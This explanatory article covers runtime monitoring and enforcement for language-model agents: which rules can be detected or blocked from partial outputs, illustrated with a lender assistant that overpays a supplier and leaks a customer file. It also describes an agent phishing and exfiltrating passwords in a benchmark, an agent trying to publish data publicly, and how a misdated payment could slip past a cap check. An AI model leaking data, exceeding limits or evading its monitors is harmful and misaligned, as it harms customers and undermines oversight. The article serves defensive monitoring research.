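# Which harmful behaviors can be detected from partial outputs or action prefixes

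## What does it mean to catch harmful behavior before it is complete?

Runtime monitoring means checking a system while it runs, rather than testing it beforehand or auditing it afterwards. In AI, this is usually done by a second program that checks what a language model is writing, or what an agent built on one is doing, and can interrupt it before it finishes. The idea comes from runtime verification, a branch of computer science that studies how to detect faults in programs from the outside as they run.

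How well early detection works depends on the harm. An insult is visible as soon as the model has written it. A fraud may take ten steps, nine of which look like ordinary office work. A lender's AI assistant can treat one ethnic group worse than another without sending any message that looks wrong.

Agents that can act for users are already on sale. OpenAI's "dots" are always-on agents that work across whichever apps a user connects, and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes safeguards that include a separate check before a dot acts. Some agents can also spend money. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents a wallet that lets agents pay without seeing the user's card details, with a security check on each purchase.

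### When words and actions take effect

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the prompt and the tokens already written, picks one, appends it, and repeats. A check run halfway through a reply can examine only the first half, because the model has not written the rest yet.

Text takes effect when somebody reads it, which in practice means when it appears on the screen, and the provider chooses that moment. AWS's manual page *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two settings for Amazon's model-hosting service. In synchronous mode, the service holds back each chunk of the reply until it passes the check. In asynchronous mode, the service sends each chunk immediately and runs the check in the background. If the check finds something, the service blocks later chunks, but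 the user may already have read the offending one. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a cruder form of this choice for checks that need the complete reply. Either harmful text reaches the user before the provider withdraws it, or every user waits for the whole answer.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes an agent as a language model in a loop. On each pass, the model reads the conversation so far and produces a message or a tool call. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. A tool call is a string of tokens, such as `transfer(to="Kestrel", amount=400)`, and the money moves only when the software executes the call.

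That gap makes actions easier to stop than streamed text, because a check can cover the entire proposed action, including every argument, and the only drawback is a delay. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a toolkit in which a developer can mark a tool as needing approval. The run then records an interruption instead of executing the call, and it resumes from the same state once someone has approved or rejected the call, which may be much later.

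A check outside the gap can easily come too late. By default, the same toolkit checks user input while the model runs, and OpenAI warns that the model may already have run tools by the time such a check triggers. Microsoft's agent platform supports checks at four points: the user's input, the proposed tool call, the tool's response and the final output. For an agent that moves money, the check on the proposed tool call matters most, and OpenAI likewise advises developers to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect.

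A *trace* is the full sequence of tokens or actions that a system produces in one run, and a *prefix* is the part seen so far. The *onset* is the first token or step at which harmful content or conduct appears. A *monitor* is a program that reads the prefix as it grows and can raise an alarm. A *gate* is a monitor that allows or blocks each output or action before it takes effect, so Amazon's synchronous mode is a gate, while its asynchronous mode is only a monitor.

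In *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a monitor's verdict on a rule is true, false, or "?", where "?" means the prefix so far doesn't settle the question. The gate in *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) can allow an action, block it, or substitute another. A blocked action has no effect on the outside world, so the gate's record of the past includes only the actions that went through.

### An assistant under four rules

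Take an assistant that does office work for a small lender. It can read the inbox, send email and transfer money, and it has to keep four rules:

- Rule A: no customer record goes to an unapproved address.
- Rule B: transfers to one recipient total at most $1,000 a day.
- Rule C: every payment is followed by a receipt.
- Rule D: loan applicants who differ only in ethnicity get the same answer.

Rules A and B simplify two policies that Ray uses for an email and payments assistant, and Rule C adapts an example of Ray's in which a confirmation must follow every payment. Rule D concerns fairness between people. Here is one day's run, with nobody intervening:

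| Step | What the assistant does | What comes back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Reads the inbox | Two invoices from a supplier, Kestrel, for $700 and $400; a loan application; a request for a customer's file from an address not on the approved list |
| 2 | Transfers $700 to Kestrel | Done |
| 3 | Emails Kestrel a receipt for $700 | Sent |
| 4 | Transfers $400 to Kestrel | Done |
| 5 | Emails the customer's file to the unlisted address | Sent |
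| 6 | Emails the loan applicant a refusal | Sent |
| 7 | Reports that the work is finished | The run ends |

The assistant breaks Rule B at step 4, when the day's total for Kestrel reaches $1,100. Neither transfer breaks the rule by itself, so a gate has to track the earlier $700. If it does, it can use the text of the second call to block the transfer before the bank acts. A monitor that sees only executed actions detects the same violation a moment later, after the money has been sent. The two invoices at step 1 add up to more than the cap, so an attentive colleague might have predicted the violation then, but the assistant could still have complied by paying the second invoice the next morning.

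Rule A is violated at step 5. Checking the address only requires looking it up in a list, but deciding whether the email contains a customer record requires reading it. Ray makes the same distinction between a cap, which a program can enforce by arithmetic, and the presence of personal data in a text, which has to be decided by a judge that makes mistakes. If the judge is correct, it can detect the violation in the draft at the first line of the record, before the email is sent.

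Rule C is harder to check early. The $400 payment at step 4 calls for a receipt, and none comes at step 5 or step 6, but the assistant hasn't broken the rule at either point because it could still send the receipt next. Bollig's verdict stays at "?" until the run ends, three steps after the payment. Computer scientists call rules like A and B safety properties, since something forbidden must never happen, and rules like C liveness properties, since something required must eventually happen. A violation can be caught sooner when the required event must come before an action rather than after it. *VIGIL* (2026), a system that enforces the written specifications of agent tools, has rules of this kind, such as requiring a file to pass validation before anything downstream uses it. A monitor can detect the violation as soon as the file is used without validation. Stopping the assistant can even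 cause a violation of Rule C, since a monitor that halts the run at step 5 over the customer's file also prevents Kestrel from getting its second receipt.

The trace of this run is not enough to show a violation of Rule D, even when it is complete. Step 6 looks harmless because the assistant has refused only one loan, and lenders normally refuse some. To detect a violation, someone has to compare this run with another in which an applicant with the same income and debts but a different ethnicity was approved. Such an applicant might turn up, or a tester could change only the ethnicity in the application and run the assistant again.

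### Noticing, predicting and preventing

The word "detection" covers three different jobs, and a system can be good at one of them and useless at another.

Noticing means detecting a violation that has already happened. With Rule B this is trivial, since the bank statement shows $1,100. It is harder when the fault is invisible and an observer has to infer it from later signs, a task known as diagnosis. In one of Bollig's examples, a system repeats the same signal, suffers a hidden error, and eventually switches permanently to a different signal. The switch proves that the error occurred, so the observer always finds out. But no fixed number of steps guarantees detection, because the old signal can continue for any finite time after the error. In another example, the signal never changes, so the observer can never detect the error.

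The value of a late warning depends on whether anyone can still repair the damage. *Agents as Software* (2026) separates recoverable mistakes, such as relying on stale data or skipping a confirmation, from irreversible violations. A monitor can correct a recoverable mistake by refreshing the data or asking for the missing evidence. After an irreversible violation, the remaining options are to abort, escalate or restart. In the lender's office, someone can still send Kestrel's receipt a day late, but nobody can take back the customer's file once it has been sent.

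A prediction is about a violation that has not happened yet. *SafetyDrift* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts violations by agents. It works out how each proposed action would change a small summary of the run's state, then looks up in a table how often runs of the same category go from that state to a violation within the next few steps. If that frequency is above a set threshold, the monitor blocks the action, adds a warning to the agent's context, pauses for a human or suggests something safer. An alarm right after the two invoices arrive at step 1 would be a prediction. Predictions rely on an estimate of prefix risk, the probability that a run continued from the current prefix ends in harm, so some of the interrupted runs would have ended without harm.

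Preventing harm means that it does not occur, which may not require a forecast. A gate that checks the proposed $400 transfer can work without predicting what the model will do, because the model has already written the proposal. Even a perfect forecast prevents nothing if it is only logged.

Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, uses a gate of this kind. The agent used to ask its user before running commands or changing files, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people stopped paying close attention to what they approved. In the newer auto mode, a classifier judges each tool call before it runs. One action it stopped inside the company looks a lot like a breach of Rule A. After an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.

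Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) also compares the classifier with human approval. The company had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more earlier prompts. They were probably less careful than an engineer working on a live database, because they were in a test environment and had no project of their own to lose. Both the testers and the classifier could stop the command before it ran, so the amount of harm they prevented depended on how often they recognized the danger.

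### How much time there is to act

Two kinds of error follow from imperfect recognition. A *false alarm* stops a harmless run, and a *miss* lets a harmful one through. Ray defines the corresponding rates for a judge that scores a single action and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold:

- false-alarm rate α = P(alarm | the action is compliant)
- miss rate β = P(no alarm | the action is a violation)

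Raising the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate α and raises the miss rate β. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier's β was 11%. The experiment could not measure α because every planted command was dangerous. Errors also accumulate over a run. If a gate wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, a harmless run of fifty actions has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of at least one false alarm.

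For streamed text, the same trade-off involves when to stop the reply. Li and colleagues stop a reply once their monitor has counted k harmful tokens in it. Raising k interrupts fewer harmless replies, but it also catches fewer harmful ones and lets the user see more of a harmful reply before it stops.

A correct alarm can therefore still fail by coming too late. The *in-time window* runs from the first sufficient evidence of harm to the last moment when someone can prevent it. For Rule B, it opens when the assistant has written the $400 figure and closes when the bank executes the transfer. Without a gate, the window might last a fraction of a second, but a gate keeps it open for as long as the check takes. For Rule C, the evidence becomes sufficient only when the run has ended, so there is no time to prevent the harm. For Rule D, the window never opens in this run.

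Pramod and colleagues build a benchmark on a closely related interval, which starts when the agent first commits to anything harmful and ends at the tool call that achieves the attacker's overall goal. In their worked example, an agent drafts a phishing email at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. It collects the passwords that come back, logs in with them, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 1 is too early, because the agent has done nothing wrong yet, and one at message 71 is too late. The median interval is 10 messages when a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, and 2 when the harmful instruction arrives hidden in a tool's output.

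Scoring monitors this way changes their ranking considerably. With false alarms on at most 10% of harmless runs, a monitor that read the whole conversation and judged its intent flagged 96% of the split-up attacks, but its first flag fell inside the window in only 17%. Nearly all of its other first flags came before the window, most of them on the user's message just before the agent's first harmful move. Pramod and colleagues count an early flag as a failure because the agent might still refuse, and the alarm would then interrupt a harmless run. A deployer guarding a bank account may well prefer the early flag.

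The end of the window is just as debatable as the start. An alarm at message 60 of the phishing run counts as in time because the stolen data has not yet gone to the attacker, but it is too late for the people whose passwords the agent had already collected.

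## Which properties can be settled from a finite prefix?

A monitor can raise an alarm in time only if the evidence becomes sufficient during the run. For some rules it never does, however long the prefix and however good the monitor. Identifying these rules is a problem in logic that computer scientists mostly solved between 1977 and 2010, while studying programs that run indefinitely, such as operating systems.

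An endless run is a simpler case to analyze than a chatbot's reply, which stops after a few hundred tokens. It also lets us distinguish questions a monitor can't settle yet from those it can never settle.

### Good and bad prefixes

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, model a run as an infinite sequence of states. A program that stops counts as one that repeats its final state forever. A rule (they call it a property) is then just a set of traces, namely the ones that comply. Write P for that set, u for a prefix, and uw for the trace that starts with u and continues with w. The main definitions are short:

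- u is a *bad prefix* if uw is outside P for every infinite continuation w.
- u is a *good prefix* if uw is in P for every infinite continuation w.
- P is a *safety property* if every trace outside P has a bad prefix.
- P is a *co-safety property* if every trace in P has a good prefix.
- P is a *liveness property* if every prefix u has at least one continuation w with uw in P. In other words, P has no bad prefixes.

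Alpern and Schneider point out that the forbidden event in a safety property must be irremediable and happen at an identifiable moment. "Irremediable" means that the violation of the rule can't be undone, even if the damage can. If the bank reverses the $400 transfer to Kestrel an hour later, the lender has its money back, but the assistant has still sent more than $1,000 in a day.

*Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, 2023) explains the same definitions with an imaginary "ghost monitor" that watches a run and keeps a list of the verdicts still possible. The list normally starts with both "true" and "false". For a safety property, the monitor removes "true" at some finite point in every run that violates the property, while for a liveness property it never removes "true".

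Co-safety is the counterpart of safety in which compliance, rather than violation, always shows up in a finite prefix. "The assistant eventually reports that it has finished" is an example, because the report proves compliance. This rule is also a liveness property, because the report could still come after any prefix.

### Every rule has a safety part and a liveness part

Many rules combine a safety property with a liveness property. Suppose the lender requires that the assistant make no transfers until a manager approves the day's payments, and that the manager eventually approve them. Any prefix that contains a transfer before approval is a bad prefix. But if the assistant makes no transfers and the manager never approves the payments, the rule is broken and no prefix proves it. Alpern and Schneider split "until" rules this way, into a safety property (nothing forbidden happens before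 the approval) and a liveness property (the approval comes).

They proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The proof constructs the two sets. Let S be the set of all traces that have no bad prefix for P. S contains P, and it is a safety property because any trace outside S has a bad prefix, and every continuation of that prefix is also outside S. S may also contain traces that violate P but have no bad prefix. Let L be the set of all traces except those violations. A trace in both S and L must be in P, so P is the intersection of S and L.

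It remains to show that L is a liveness property. Take any prefix u. If u has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If it doesn't, u is a bad prefix, so all its continuations are outside S, and L contains everything outside S. Either way, u has a continuation in L. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) gives a different proof of the theorem, with every step checked by a proof assistant.

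S is the half that is useful for monitoring because it determines which violations an early alarm could catch with certainty. A violation of P has a bad prefix exactly when it falls outside S. If P is a pure liveness property, S contains every trace, so no violation has a bad prefix.

S depends on the policy as a whole, so examining each clause separately can miss it. Alpern and Schneider also prove that in any system with at least two states, every property is the intersection of two liveness properties. For example, "from some point on, the assistant sends no more email" and "the assistant sends email infinitely often" are both liveness properties, and no prefix violates either one. But no behavior can satisfy both, so even the empty prefix violates a policy that contains them.

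### Temporal logic and the third verdict

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is the usual notation for such rules. Its formulas are built from statements that are true or false at each step, such as "this step is a payment", and only three of its operators matter here:

- G p ("always p"): p holds at this step and every later one.
- F p ("eventually p"): p holds at this step or some later one.
- p U q ("p until q"): q holds at this step or some later one, and p holds at every step before that.

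Rule B becomes G (today's total for each recipient ≤ $1,000), and Rule C becomes G (payment → F receipt). Operators can be nested. For example, G F p means that at every step there is still a p to come, so p happens infinitely often.

Ordinary LTL gives a verdict on an infinite trace, but a monitor only ever has a finite prefix. In the three-valued version of Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, the verdict on a prefix is true if the prefix is good, false if it is bad, and "?" otherwise. Bollig's monitors use these verdicts. A verdict of true or false is permanent, because every continuation of a longer prefix is also a continuation of the shorter one.

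A monitor that checks the clauses of a compound rule separately and then combines the results can miss a verdict that the prefix already supports, which can delay an alarm. This happens because the verdict on a compound rule does not always follow from the verdicts on its parts. Amjad and colleagues give the example "eventually a, or eventually not a". The first step must satisfy one or the other, so the rule is true before anything has happened, yet each half on its own has the verdict "?".

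### What "monitorable" promises

A rule is *monitorable* if every prefix has some finite extension that is good or bad, so a verdict is still possible however the run has gone so far. Bollig credits this notion to Pnueli and Zaks. Amjad and colleagues credit it to Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, and attribute a weaker condition to Pnueli and Zaks, which requires only that at least one good or bad prefix exists. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) finds that the original definition can be read both ways.

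All safety properties are monitorable. After any prefix, either a violation is still possible, in which case some finite continuation leads to a bad prefix, or no violation is possible and the prefix is already good. The same argument, with good and bad prefixes swapped, shows that all co-safety properties are monitorable.

"Infinitely often p" is not monitorable. After any prefix, the run complies if p holds at every later step and doesn't comply if p never holds again, so the verdict is always "?". "Every p is eventually followed by q" is not monitorable for the same reason, as Amjad and colleagues show for requests and acknowledgements. Any prefix can continue with only acknowledgements, which complies, or with only requests, which doesn't. Rule C has this form, with payments as the requests and receipts as the acknowledgements.

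For some monitorable rules, a monitor can confirm compliance but never detect a violation. One example is "always p, or eventually q". Suppose the lender requires that either all transfers stay under the cap or a manager signs off at some point. After any prefix, the manager could sign off at the next step and make the rule permanently true, so the rule is monitorable. For the same reason, it has no bad prefix. If the assistant exceeds the cap and no manager ever signs off, the rule is broken, but the monitor's verdict stays at "?" forever. Bollig lists a rule of this form as monitorable but neither safety nor co-safety.

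Aceto and colleagues discuss a rule with the opposite gap. It requires that a run never fail and that it eventually succeed. Any prefix containing a failure is a bad prefix, so this rule is also monitorable. A run with neither failure nor success breaks the rule, but no finite prefix shows the violation.

| Rule | If a run breaks it, does a prefix prove that? | If a run keeps it, does a prefix prove that? | Monitorable |
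| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always p | Always | Never | Yes |
| Eventually q | Never | Always | Yes |
| p until q | Sometimes | Always | Yes |
| Always p, or eventually q | Never | Sometimes | Yes |
| Never f, and eventually s | Sometimes | Never | Yes |
| Infinitely often p | Never | Never | No |
| Every p is eventually followed by q | Never | Never | No |

Only the second column matters for catching harm, and we can infer little about it from monitorability. Some researchers therefore use a stricter definition. In *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026) call a rule violation-monitorable only if some monitor catches every violation and raises no false alarms. The properties that meet this definition are the safety properties, and "always p" is the only one in the table.

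The gap also leads developers to waste effort on alarm code for violations that no monitor can detect, as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020) describe in *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages*. Their tool takes an LTL rule and determines whether a monitor could detect violations, compliance, both or neither. It can also make the same check partway through a run. If the current prefix is "ugly", meaning that no extension of it is good or bad, the developer can safely switch the monitor off.

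### When the output has a maximum length

Real outputs are finite, and a complete reply has no continuations, so every rule about it has a definite verdict. Amara and colleagues note that monitoring tools built on finite traces avoid the problem this way, since every property becomes monitorable. That includes Rule C and even "infinitely often", once someone has decided what "infinitely often" should mean for a finite run.

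Agent developers mostly work in this finite setting. *AgentLTL* (2026) presents a language for rules about tool calls, inspired by a version of LTL for finite traces. It uses the same rules to score finished runs and to enforce compliance during a run. In one of its examples, a programming assistant answers a question in identical words in two runs, but looks something up in only one of them. A rule requiring a lookup before the answer distinguishes the two runs, which checking the answer can't do. The run without a lookup violates this rule, and its bad prefix ends where the answer begins.

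All this assumes that the monitor can detect when a run has ended. Aceto and colleagues study traces that may stop at any point without notice. In that setting, a monitor can settle every run only for trivial rules, which either every trace keeps or every trace breaks. This is because a run that stops before its first step is still a complete run, so the monitor would have to give a verdict on it before seeing anything. Verdicts are permanent, so every other run would get the same one. In an office, the corresponding problem is an agent that crashes after making a payment, which may look from the outside just like an agent that is still working.

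With a visible end, the question becomes how early the verdict can come. Suppose a medical chatbot must include a fixed warning of 20 tokens somewhere in each reply, and a reply can have at most 500 tokens. After n tokens without any of the warning, 500 − n places remain. The warning still fits as long as 500 − n ≥ 20, so even after 480 tokens the model could comply by using all the remaining space for it. If token 481 is not the first token of the warning, only 19 places are left and the prefix is bad. More generally, if the last m tokens of the reply are the first m tokens of the warning (taking the largest such m), the verdict becomes false once

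500 − n < 20 − m.

So the earliest proof of a missing warning comes after 96% of the maximum length. Most replies are shorter than the maximum, and for them the proof comes even later relative to the reply's length. If the model ends its reply after 180 tokens, the verdict stays "?" until the end marker, and by then a user reading the stream has seen all of the medical advice without the warning.

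By contrast, when a 20-token text is forbidden, the violation is certain once the text's last token appears. This can happen as early as token 20, regardless of the reply's maximum length.

The provider can get an earlier verdict by changing the rule. If the warning has to be complete within the first D tokens, a reply that hasn't begun it by token D − 19 has already broken the rule, and a reply that has begun it by then will satisfy or break the rule by token D. For D = 50, those are tokens 31 and 50. If the warning has to open the reply, the first wrong token breaks the rule. Letting the model phrase the warning in its own words delays the verdict, because the shortest acceptable wording then determines how late the warning can start. With a wording of six tokens, the violation would not be certain until token 495.

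The three-valued verdict is still "?" at token 470, even though the reply is already wishing the user a good day, because it counts every continuation equally, however improbable. Bollig's definition counts only the continuations that a model of the system allows. This makes little difference for text, since a language model gives almost any next token some probability, but it can help with agents. If the lender's assistant permanently loses access to email just after step 4, no possible continuation contains the second receipt, and a monitor that knows about the lost access can report the violation of Rule C immediately.

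### Deadlines

A cap on length acts as a deadline, but an explicit deadline usually gives a much earlier verdict and also works for endless runs. *Efficient Monitoring of Timed Properties* (2022) gives an example in which b must follow within 30 time units whenever a happens. When a happens at time 20 and b doesn't follow, the verdict is false as soon as the clock passes 50. Without the 30-unit limit, the verdict would be "?" (inconclusive) after every finite prefix.

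A monitor needs a clock to detect a missed deadline, because the evidence is the absence of an action. If it runs only when the agent makes a tool call, it will not detect that a deadline has passed while the agent is idle.

Adding a deadline turns Rule C into a safety property. Suppose each receipt must go out within an hour of the payment. If the assistant pays Kestrel $400 at 10:00 and sends no receipt, the violation is certain just after 11:00, whatever the assistant does afterward. But a receipt sent at 11:30 satisfies the original Rule C and breaks the new one, so whoever sets the deadline is choosing to count some late receipts as failures in exchange for an earlier alarm.

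If a rule has several parts, putting a deadline on one of them may not make every violation detectable from a finite prefix. Amara and colleagues examine a rule under which every a must be followed by b within a few time units, and then by another a at any later time. If b arrives promptly but a never returns, the run breaks the rule, but no finite prefix is enough to prove it. The lender would have the same problem if receipts were due within an hour and the accounts department had to file them "eventually". A prefix could show that a receipt was late, but not that it would never be filed.

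Amara and colleagues also give a general test. If every "until" in a formula has a time limit, including those implicit in "always" and "eventually", a monitor can settle every run as compliant or violating. The hourly version of Rule C fails this test because its opening "always" has no limit. A monitor can catch every violation of it but can never certify an endless run as compliant. A designer may also want to know in advance whether a verdict could come within a given number of steps. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (2025) shows that, for rules written as automata with clocks, an algorithm can decide this for violations, but none can for compliance.

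Some rules let a finite prefix reveal a violation without setting a deadline. Henzinger and colleagues contrast "every request is eventually granted", a liveness property, with "no second request before the first is granted", a safety property. The lender could similarly forbid a new payment to any supplier who still owes it a receipt. A third payment to Kestrel would then have violated the rule immediately. There was no third payment that day, though, so this rule would not have caught the missing receipt.

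### Classifying the lender's rules

Rules A and B are safety properties, and their shortest bad prefixes in the day's run end at steps 5 and 4, respectively. Neither rule can be certified while the assistant is still working, so a clean record at noon means only that no violation has happened yet. But the verdict on Rule B for a single day's transfers becomes final at midnight.

Whether a finite prefix can settle rule C depends on how the lender words it. As written, the rule isn't monitorable for an assistant that never stops, and in the day's run the verdict turns false only at the end. If the receipt had to come within two steps of the payment, the verdict would turn false at step 6, and if it had to be the next action, at step 5.

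Another option is to give a provisional verdict at every step, as if the run had just ended. Amjad and colleagues describe a four-valued logic that does this by adding "presumably true" and "presumably false" to the two permanent verdicts. For Rule C, the provisional verdict is presumably true after step 1, presumably false after step 2, presumably true again after step 3, and presumably false from step 4 until the end. This is useful when someone halts the run, because it shows that a receipt is outstanding. It would be useless as an alarm, because it would go off after every payment, including the first, whose receipt followed at the next step.

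These classifications describe the rules and assume that the monitor can observe what happened. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applied a temporal-logic monitor to recorded attacks from two agent-security benchmarks and found that the monitor's value depends as much on what the trace records as on what the rule language can express. If the lender's log contains the tool names but not the addresses, Rule A is still a safety property, but a monitor reading that log can't catch the leaked file. Records can also be faulty. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) analyzes what monitors can still establish when observations are lost, corrupted or out of order. Losing the entry for the $700 transfer, for example, would hide the violation of Rule B.

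Rule D fits none of these classes because it compares one run with another, so it isn't a set of traces. Rules about a set of traces taken together are called hyperproperties.

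## What can be prevented by blocking or delaying outputs and actions?

By the time a bad prefix is complete, the violation it proves has already happened. Preventing the violation requires software that can interfere with the run. The rules this software can enforce depend on whether it can only halt the run or can also block single actions, delay them, or add new ones.

Halting is the simplest option. Ray credits Schneider (2000) with showing that a monitor that can only watch a program's steps and halt it can enforce safety properties but no others. Enforcement here has two requirements, which Cassar (2018) calls soundness and transparency in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*. An enforcer is sound if no run breaks the rule while it is in charge, and transparent if it leaves compliant runs alone. Without the transparency requirement, a monitor could trivially prevent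 every leak and overpayment by halting the lender's assistant before step 1.

If a rule isn't a safety property, some violation of it has no bad prefix, so the program could still comply after any step of that run. A monitor must therefore either let the violation through or halt the run at a step where it would also halt a compliant run that began the same way. For example, halting after the $400 payment at step 4 is justified only if no receipt is coming, and the first four steps don't show whether one is.

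### Holding actions back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) studied a more powerful enforcer, the edit automaton, which can suppress a program's actions and insert actions of its own. It can delay an action by suppressing it at first and inserting it later, once it is clear from the run that the action is acceptable.

This is enough to enforce Rule C. The automaton holds each payment until the assistant sends the receipt, then executes the payment and the receipt in that order. Applied to the lender's day, with the assistant proposing the same actions as before, it would work like this:

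| The assistant proposes | What takes effect | Still held back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transfer of $700 | Nothing | $700 transfer |
| Receipt for $700 | $700 transfer, then its receipt | Nothing |
| Transfer of $400 | Nothing | $400 transfer |
| Email with the customer's file | The email | $400 transfer |
| Refusal to the loan applicant | The refusal | $400 transfer |
| End of the run | The run ends | $400 transfer, never released |

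Kestrel doesn't get its $400, but no payment goes out without a receipt. The customer's file still leaks because this automaton enforces only Rule C.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker showed that edit automata can enforce renewal properties. An infinite run satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes would satisfy it if the run ended there. At each of those prefixes, the automaton can release all the actions it has buffered. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so is Rule C.

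Buffering is awkward for agents because an agent usually waits for the result of one action before choosing the next. In the original run, the assistant saw "Done" before it wrote the first receipt. If the transfer tool returns nothing while the payment is on hold, the assistant keeps waiting and doesn't write the receipt that the automaton is waiting for. If the tool returns "Done", the assistant acts on a false result. Returning "queued" avoids both problems if the assistant will write a receipt for a queued payment. Ray points to mandatory-results automata, a later model by Ligatti and Reddy (2010) that covers the returned results as well as the actions.

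For receipts, insertion alone may be more practical. A receipt contains only the payee, the amount and the date, so the lender's software could send any missing receipt when the assistant tries to end the run. Kestrel would then get its money without delay. This works only if the software can detect the end of the run and the missing action is simple enough for a program to carry out.

### What a gate can enforce

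Ray's gate has fewer options than an edit automaton because it must decide on each action as soon as the agent proposes it and can't release a blocked action later. Ray also uses a stricter form of transparency, which requires every action in a compliant proposed run to take effect at the step where the agent proposes it, so even a delay counts as interference.

Ray's theorem concerns rules that at least one run satisfies. A gate can enforce such a rule if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate can determine from the executed actions and the new proposal whether the resulting prefix is bad. Ray calls every prefix that isn't bad "good", which is a broader use of the term than in the previous section, where a good prefix guarantees compliance.

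One direction of the proof constructs the gate. The gate records the executed actions and blocks any proposed action that would complete a bad prefix when added to that record. The executed run therefore never contains a bad prefix, which for a safety property means it contains no violation. A compliant run has no bad prefixes, so the gate never blocks anything in it.

For Rule B, the record can be one running total per recipient per day. After the gate blocks the $400 transfer at step 4, Kestrel's total is still $700, so the gate would allow a transfer of $300. The date has to come from a trusted clock, or the assistant could get around the cap by putting tomorrow's date on today's payment.

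The other direction shows that no gate can enforce a rule that isn't a safety property. Such a rule has a violating run x without a bad prefix. Every prefix of x is therefore also the beginning of some compliant run. Now suppose the agent proposes the actions of x one at a time:

1. The first action of x also begins a compliant run, so a transparent gate must allow it.
2. Suppose the gate has allowed the first t − 1 actions. Some compliant run begins with the first t actions of x. At step t the gate has the same history and the same proposal in both runs, so it must make the same decision, and transparency requires it to allow the action.
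3. By induction, the gate allows every action of x, and the complete run breaks the rule.

Ray's main example is the pay-then-confirm rule behind Rule C. When an agent proposes a payment, the gate can't distinguish a run in which the agent will confirm it from one in which the agent will do nothing more. The gate has to allow the payment, because blocking it would also block runs in which the agent would confirm. If the agent then does nothing more, the money has gone out with no confirmation.

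Ray's proof has a gap at the last step of the induction. The formal definition of soundness requires only that no executed prefix be bad, and x has no bad prefixes, so a gate that executes all of x counts as sound. By that definition, a gate that allowed everything would count as enforcing Rule C. The argument works if soundness means that the complete executed run satisfies the rule, which is how Ray uses the word in the payment example.

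Randomizing the gate's decisions, replacing actions, and predicting what the agent will do next all leave the class of enforceable rules unchanged. Randomizing doesn't help because a transparent gate must allow each action of x with probability one. Replacing the payment with a different action changes the compliant run, and replacing it with an equivalent payment recreates the problem. Substitution can still make a block less disruptive when a safe alternative exists.

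The gate fails on Rule C because Ray's transparency requirement forbids waiting. Ray attributes the gap between gates and edit automata to irreversibility, since nobody can take back an executed payment, but the lender could hold a payment for an hour before the bank executes it. Where a short wait is acceptable, software in front of the bank can do more than the theorem implies.

In other cases, the theorem guarantees only that a gate can prevent a violation, not that the required action will happen. Suppose the lender requires the receipt to be the next action after a payment. This is a safety property, and a gate enforces it by blocking everything else after the $400 transfer. If the assistant never proposes the receipt, the gate blocks every later action it proposes, so the executed run contains no bad prefix but Kestrel never gets a receipt.

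A deadline in hours is even harder to enforce, because the rule can be broken just by time passing, which a gate can't stop. Ray's traces contain only actions that the gate controls, so the theorem doesn't cover this case. Ray cites Basin and colleagues (2013) for a theory that distinguishes events an enforcer can control from those it can only observe.

The theorem also assumes that questions about meaning, such as whether an email contains a customer record, are answered correctly. If a classifier answers them and makes mistakes, false alarms and misses return.

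### Checking a rule before using it

A developer who writes a rule for a gate may want to know whether it can ever block anything. A typo could turn Rule B into a rule that every run satisfies, and the lender might not notice until after an overpayment. Ray shows that whether a program can check this for every rule depends on the language used to write the rules.

No algorithm can detect every rule that forbids nothing if the language lets rules use two counters that can be raised, lowered and tested for zero. The proof uses a Minsky machine, a simple computer with two such counters and a list of instructions. No program can determine, for every Minsky machine, whether it eventually halts. Ray turns each machine into a rule that executes one more instruction every time the agent takes a certain action, and the agent breaks the rule when the machine halts. The rule forbids something if and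 only if the machine halts, so a program that could detect every rule that forbids nothing could also solve the halting problem.

A gate can still enforce any of these rules, because it only has to execute one instruction per action.

Ray also describes a language in which the check is always possible. Its counters only go up, and a rule may compare a counter, or a counter plus the proposed amount, only with a fixed number. Each recipient has separate counters, and a rule can't compare one recipient's counters with another's. The proof reduces the endless possibilities to a finite number in two steps:

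- With a cap of $1,000 and whole-dollar amounts, every total above the cap has the same consequences. The checker needs only the values 0 to 1,000 and "over", which makes 1,002 values.
- Recipients don't affect one another. If some run breaks the cap for Kestrel, the payments to Kestrel alone also break it, so it is enough to check a single recipient.

The memory this check needs grows at most polynomially with the length of the rule, though the running time can grow much faster. The language can express spending caps, rate limits, "log in before reading the file" and "send nothing after the user has withdrawn permission". It can also express daily limits, because each day starts a new counter and so no counter has to go back down.

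A rule that total payments to a supplier never exceed its total invoices falls outside the language, because it compares two counters. Both counters only go up, but their difference can go up and down, so allowing such comparisons would bring back the undecidable case. The lender could still enforce this rule, and a programmer could easily see that it isn't empty, but the lender would no longer have a checker guaranteed to work on every rule in the language.

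### Holding text back

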